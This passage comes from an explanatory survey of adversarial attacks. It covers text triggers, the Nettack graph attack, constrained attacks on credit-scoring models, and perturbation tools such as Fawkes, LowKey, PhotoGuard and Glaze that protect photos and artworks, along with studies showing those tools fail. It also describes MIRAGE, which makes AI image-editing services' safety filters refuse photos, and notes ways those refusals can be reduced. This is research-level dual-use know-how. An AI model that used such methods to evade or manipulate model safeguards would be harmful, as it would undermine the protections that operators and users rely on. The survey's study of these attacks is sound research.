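Wallace and colleagues also report in their abstract that a trigger made a model give a chosen answer to 72% of "why" questions. They got that figure with a shortened trigger, which they selected by querying the model they tested it on. The original trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time on the model it was built for.

Nonsense triggers are easy to spot, so *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) both aim for triggers that read naturally.

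### Why can a graph attack leave the target untouched?

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as papers and citations or accounts and friendships. A graph convolutional network (GCN) classifies a node by repeatedly mixing its features with those of its neighbors. Suppose a GCN labels a paper "theory" when the average score of the paper and its neighbors is positive. If the paper and its two neighbors each score 1, the average is 1. If an attacker then links the paper to two others with scores of −2, the average becomes (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, and the label changes even though the paper's text is the same. With two rounds of mixing, neighbors of neighbors also count, so an attacker can change a node's label by altering only the nodes around it.

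*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) builds an attack called Nettack on this idea. Nettack uses a surrogate GCN without the nonlinear function between its two layers, so the exact effect of any single change is quick to calculate. Gradients predicted these effects poorly and sometimes had the wrong sign. At each step, Nettack considers every permitted way to add or remove a link or switch a feature on or off. It makes the change that most favors a wrong class, and repeats this until it has used up its budget.

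Two further limits are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. The first concerns degrees, the numbers of links that nodes have. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d is roughly proportional to d^−α. Nettack fits this curve to the original graph, to the altered graph and to both together, and compares the log-likelihoods l:

Λ = 2(l_original + l_altered − l_both)

If one curve fits both graphs as well as two separate curves, Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below 0.004, a limit that even two samples from the same distribution would exceed 95% of the time. Because the test covers the whole graph, it could miss a change that is large for one node.

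The second limit is on features, which in the citation network Cora-ML are the words in each paper's abstract. Nettack may add a word only if that word has appeared often enough alongside words the paper already contains. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to neural network papers, although no paper in that class used the word.

Nettack needed about three changes on average to fool the surrogate. The researchers then tested the altered graphs on an ordinary GCN with its parameters fixed, which is the evasion setting. Changes to the target node were extremely successful, while changes limited to five of its neighbors worked less reliably. The researchers plot these results node by node and give no overall rate. Their best-known result, a drop in a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1%, comes from retraining the network on the altered graph, so it measures poisoning.

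### Graph defenses under adaptive attack

Nettack tends to link dissimilar nodes, and several defenses look for such links. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between nodes with too few features in common. An attacker who knows this rule can get around it by adding links only between nodes that share enough features.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, categorized 49 published defenses and attacked seven popular ones, chosen before any experiments. Earlier tests had mostly used graphs altered to fool an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN), while the new attacks took each defense into account. Breaking Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work. Breaking SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad structure of the graph, took three days because its gradients were unstable and the researchers had to replace the unstable step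 with a simpler approximation.

For attacks on the whole graph, they let each link take a value between 0 and 1 during gradient descent, then treated the changes as probabilities and sampled discrete graphs from them. Their loss gives little weight to nodes that are already misclassified, which avoids wasting effort on them, a problem also seen in segmentation attacks. For attacks on single nodes, trying every possible link change and keeping the best one usually worked better than PGD or Nettack.

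Measured robustness was 40% lower on average than in the earlier kind of test. This average covers evasion and poisoning attacks at many budgets. For whole-graph attacks, it counts only accuracy above that of a network that ignores links, because below that level a defender would do better to discard the graph. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24% after an attacker changed 2% of the links.

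Even these attacks may be far from the strongest possible. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search that works directly on links and needs no gradients. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack.

*GPromptShield* (2026) argues that defenses should stop relying on hand-picked signs of tampering, and describes a detector trained on adversarial links instead. Such a detector needs the same kind of adaptive test. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that real attackers may have less freedom than these experiments assume. A fraudster can create links from accounts they control but usually cannot delete a friendship between strangers.

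### A credit application

Suppose a bank's model rejects an application for $12,000 over 36 months at 12% annual interest. The monthly payment is $398.57. An attack designed for images might lower the applicant's age by 3.2 years, change the term to 47.3 months and leave the payment as it was. This breaks three rules:

- **Some fields cannot change.** The applicant cannot alter their age or past bankruptcies.
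- **Fields have permitted values.** The lender may offer only 36 or 60 months.
- **Some fields depend on others.** With a term of 60 months, the payment must be $266.93.

Changing some fields also has greater drawbacks for the attacker than changing others. A loan applicant loses nothing by choosing another loan purpose on a form, but borrowing less defeats part of their aim, and inventing income may require forged documents. An Lp norm treats these changes alike once the values are on the same scale. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) therefore describes the attacker's problem in terms of a cost for each perturbation, a benefit and a set of permitted changes, much as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam. Some successful changes are not attacks, since a smaller loan may really be safer and the bank may be right to approve it.

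*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 38 enforced permitted values and formats, and 33 respected fields that cannot change, but only 13 did both and also accounted for the links between fields.

### Attacks that obey the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) turns each rule into a penalty that is zero only when the row satisfies the rule. For the payment rule, the penalty could be the difference between the stated and correct payments. If an attacker changed the term to 60 months but kept the old payment, the penalty would be about 132. The attack raises the model's loss while lowering the penalties, and changes only the fields the attacker controls. It then repairs the violations it can, for instance by recalculating the payment, and checks the result.

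The later version, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), combines a gradient attack with a genetic search, which is slower but does not need the rules to be differentiable. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes two other methods. LowProFool favours changes to fields that experts consider less important. CaFA finds rules in the data and moves each altered row to the nearest point that satisfies them.

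*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the combined attack to test more than 200 neural networks on five tasks. One task uses real credit applications with 28 fields and nine nonlinear rules. The table shows the results for five network designs on that task.

| Network | Ordinary training: clean | Under attack | Adversarial training: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
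| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to 54%. Adversarial training greatly helped the first two and badly hurt the last two. The accuracy figures probably cover only applications that the bank should reject, because TabNet's clean accuracy is 0.0%, and a two-class model would be unlikely to get every answer wrong on a mixture of both classes. A model that rejected every application would then score 100%, so a high score in the table does not prove that a model is useful.

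Simonetto and colleagues warn that testing with attacks that ignore the rules makes models look more robust than they are. This is true if the system rejects invalid rows, because the attack then wastes attempts on them. If the tester counts invalid rows as successes, models look less robust than they are. With ordinary training, a network's robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict its robustness to constrained ones.

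On the malware task, no network's accuracy fell below 92% under attack. Each file has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in every rule, so the attack may have missed valid changes. The benchmark also leaves out tree ensembles, which often do better than neural networks on tables. Kantchelian and colleagues had found tree ensembles easy to evade on digits.

Recent work shows that the choice of test still matters. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran the original version of HopSkipJump, which filled a category field with invalid values. Adding constraints fixed this and took little extra time. *FraudBench* (2026) measures how conclusions about the robustness of financial models change with the test protocol.

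## Can adversarial perturbations protect photographs and artworks?

People can also use adversarial perturbations to protect their own pictures from models they do not control. Someone might perturb a photograph before posting it so that a face recognizer cannot match it to them, or an artist might perturb a painting so that an image generator cannot copy its style.

### How a recognizer matches faces

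Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish verification from identification. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. Identification compares one face with many others to find out who it is. Protection tools try to disrupt identification.

A face recognition system finds the face in a photograph and aligns it. A neural network called a feature extractor then turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for all photographs of the same person. The system compares the embedding with those in a gallery of labeled photographs, which a company can collect from social media, and returns the name attached to the closest one.

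Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and Alice's face normally gives about (1, 0). She posts only perturbed photographs, with embeddings near (0, 1). A security camera then captures her face, and the image's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). That embedding is 1.27 from her gallery photographs but only 0.22 from Bob's, at (0.8, 0.3), so the system identifies her as Bob.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, move a photograph's embedding towards that of a person who looks very different. With Φ as the feature extractor and x_T as a photograph of that other person, their tool minimizes:

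distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)) subject to size(δ) < ρ

It measures the perturbation's size with a score based on SSIM instead of an Lp norm. The other person does not have to be in the gallery, because Alice's real face only needs to be closer to someone else's photographs than to her own.

Fawkes is a form of poisoning rather than an evasion attack, because it perturbs the images that the recognizer later learns from or stores for comparison, not the photograph from the security camera.

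When Fawkes and the recognizer used the same feature extractor, the recognizer misidentified every new photograph of the protected person. The perturbations worked less well against other extractors, but Shan and colleagues raised the protection rate to at least 95% by adversarially training the extractor that generated them. They also tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ with photographs of one of the researchers. After receiving 50 perturbed photographs, all three services failed to identify the researcher in 32 ordinary ones. But in another experiment, the protection rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's photographs were unperturbed, which is a serious problem for people whose friends post pictures of them.

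Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, push the embedding away from the person's own face without choosing anyone else's. Their tool maximizes the average of this expression over four feature extractors f:

½(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(G(x′))‖²) − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

G blurs the image slightly, so the perturbation also has to work after smoothing. The last term penalizes visible changes. The table shows how often two services identified 100 protected people in new photographs. Amazon's gallery also contained about a million photographs of other people.

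| Service and test | Unprotected gallery | Protected with Fawkes | Protected with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters because police may work from a list of suspects. The results for Fawkes are far worse than its developers reported, and they are better evidence because the original test on these services covered only one person. Different definitions of a match may explain part of the gap on Amazon. Shan and colleagues relied on Amazon's similarity threshold, but a photograph can fall below a threshold and still be closer to the gallery of the person it shows than to anyone else's.

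LowKey did less well on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, even with LowKey at its strongest setting, Amazon listed the right person among the 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time. The perturbations are also visible. LowKey changes skin texture and adds spots, and Fawkes can leave marks that look like a mustache. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes slightly smaller, Amazon's success rate in the main test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

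### A published photograph cannot adapt

An evasion attacker can study the finished model before choosing a perturbation, but people who perturb their photographs to protect them have to choose first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this makes the protection hopeless. Once a company has copied a photograph, the photograph's owner cannot change the perturbation in that copy, but the company can retrain or replace its recognizer at any time. The researchers tested both options on photographs of 530 celebrities.

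**Retraining.** Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on photographs of faces it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for half of the celebrities, then retrained a feature extractor to recognize each of them with or without a perturbation. Before retraining, the extractor misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After retraining, protected people were no harder to identify than anyone else. Such retraining is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations do not adapt to the new model. Another network detected protected photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard them, or the police could scrutinize the people who use such tools.

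A perturbation that protects a photograph from one face recognizer may fail against its replacement. The original version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only the extractor it was designed against. An April 2021 update worked against several others, but not against the recognizer MagFace or a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

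Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a company can wait for better models. These results are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results show that the perturbations did not transfer to some other models, but not that this was because those models were newer. An experiment on ImageNet tests the effect of time more directly. Perturbations made with four networks that were state of the art in 2015 fooled other networks of that period but hardly affected later ones.

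Updating Fawkes does not protect photographs already posted with the old version. The new version caused one extractor to misidentify protected people every time, but the error rate was 6% when half of a person's photographs still had the old protection. Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof, but expected protection tools to keep pace with recognizers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that there can be no arms race, because a company can apply each new model to photographs it collected earlier. Even a perfect tool would come too late for people who already have unprotected pictures online. The researchers therefore call for legislation.

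### Which part of an image generator does each tool attack?

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. They edit an image in four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation.
2. The software adds random noise to this list.
3. A denoiser predicts the noise, and the software removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt.
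4. A decoder turns the result back into an image.

Training the denoiser minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t)‖², where ε is the added noise, z is the noisy latent representation at step t, and ε_θ(z, t) is the denoiser's prediction of ε. Someone can copy a person's face or an artist's style by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing this training on a few pictures of that person or by that artist.

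Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which protects a photograph against editing. It offers two attacks, both using PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The simpler one targets the encoder E and minimizes:

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²

Here z_target could be the latent representation of a plain gray image. The second attack minimizes the distance between the final edited image and a gray one, so its gradient has to pass through the denoising steps. This takes so much memory that the researchers used only a few of the steps.

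In one example, the prompt turned a photograph of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture. The encoder attack spoiled the picture but left the men in wedding suits, while the second attack removed the suits too. Over 60 edits, the average SSIM between edits of protected and unprotected photographs was 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the second, compared with 0.75 for random noise alone. The test probably favors PhotoGuard because Salman and colleagues looked for a random seed that gave a good edit of the original photograph and reused it on the protected one. A forger could instead look for a seed that suits the protected version.

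The other tools mainly try to disrupt fine-tuning:

- **AdvDM** raises the denoising loss, so the denoiser predicts the noise badly on a protected artwork.
- **Mist** can combine this with an attack on the encoder, and descriptions of it differ. *DCT-Shield* (2025) calls it a mixture of the two, while Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, class it as an encoder attack.
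- **Anti-DreamBooth** also raises the denoiser's error. It protects people whose photographs someone might use to fine-tune a model that produces fake pictures of them.
- **Glaze**, from some of the researchers behind Fawkes, shifts an artwork's latent representation towards another style. A model that trains on such images learns the wrong style for that artist, according to *Glaze* (2023).

### Do the protections survive simple processing?

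Style is hard to measure automatically, so Glaze's developers asked people whether imitations of an artist's style were successful. According to a summary by Hönig and colleagues, imitations succeeded 96% of the time when the model had trained on unprotected art and 6% of the time when it had trained on protected art.

Hönig and colleagues then tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 images per artist and showed people pairs of imitations, one based on protected art and one on unprotected art. If people prefer the imitation based on protected art 50% of the time, no protection is left. The earlier Glaze figures imply that people would prefer it at most 10% of the time, because they would do so only if it succeeded or the other imitation failed.

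With Glaze, the rate was 30% when the researchers made no attempt to remove the perturbations and only used a standard fine-tuning program slightly different from the one in the Glaze study. After simple processing with widely available tools, the median rate was above 40% for all three protections. It was similar for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

Hönig and colleagues describe the best imitations of protected art as indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. This is a little too strong for any single method, since people still preferred the imitation of unprotected art more often. They preferred the imitation of protected art at least 50% of the time when the researchers tried four methods and used people's ratings to select the best result for each picture, but the imitation of unprotected art got only one attempt. The comparison is uneven but realistic,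 because a forger can also make several attempts. The raters were not artists, but they resemble the customers an artist might lose.

PhotoGuard had a similar weakness. Two months after its release, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that ordinary image compression undid its encoder attack. Salman and colleagues had warned that cropping, filters or rotation might do the same, and suggested making the perturbations more robust.

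The Glaze team had objected to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, because its developers relied on automatic scores and it worked poorly for artists who were not already famous. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections in their study. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in that study. Hönig and colleagues reply that the update does nothing for art already online, and that someone could adapt a new method to defeat it.

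In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which learns from examples what a tool's perturbations look like, then detects and removes them from new images. They developed it mainly against Nightshade, a tool that tampers with training data.

### Triggering the safety filter

PhotoGuard needs the gradients of the model it attacks, and the companies behind the most capable image editors keep their models secret. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and two newer tools against OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. None of the tools protected more than a small share of images.

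MIRAGE instead targets the filters that these services use to reject forbidden images. It perturbs a photograph so that several public models give it an embedding similar to that of sexually explicit material. The aim is for the companies' filters to make the same mistake, so that the service refuses to edit the photograph whatever the prompt. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, more than 88% of attempted edits failed on each service.

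Blurring, compression and simulated screenshots barely weakened the protection, and the lowest refusal rate after any simple alteration was 72%. Stronger countermeasures were more effective. GPT-Image refused only about 56% of the photographs after another image model had cleaned them, and an opposing perturbation cut refusals by Gemini and Grok to 12.5%, although it also changed the faces. Someone who edits the photograph with a model on their own computer avoids the filter altogether. Results on Grok also changed considerably within a few weeks in June 2026, probably because xAI had updated its service without announcing it.

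This approach could also hurt the photograph's owner, since a social network with a similar filter might remove the picture or restrict the account that posted it.

### Whom do the tools help?

The tools are most useful against a casual copier who puts a picture straight into the kind of model the protection was designed for. Even then, the results for Glaze show that a small difference in software can weaken the protection, and artists cannot check how well it works for them. A determined copier can clean the picture, try several methods and keep the best result.

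Future models are the hardest problem, because the perturbation has to keep working for as long as copies of the picture exist. Salman and colleagues propose that developers train each new model to fail on pictures that carry existing perturbations. People protecting their pictures would then no longer be at a disadvantage for having to act first, but a forger could still use a model whose developer had not cooperated.

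False confidence in a protection tool can leave people worse off than having no tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that privacy-conscious people might post photographs they would otherwise never have posted, and Hönig and colleagues worry that artists might be less careful with their work. Someone who would post a picture anyway loses only some image quality by protecting it, but the protection is too unreliable to justify posting a picture that would otherwise stay private.
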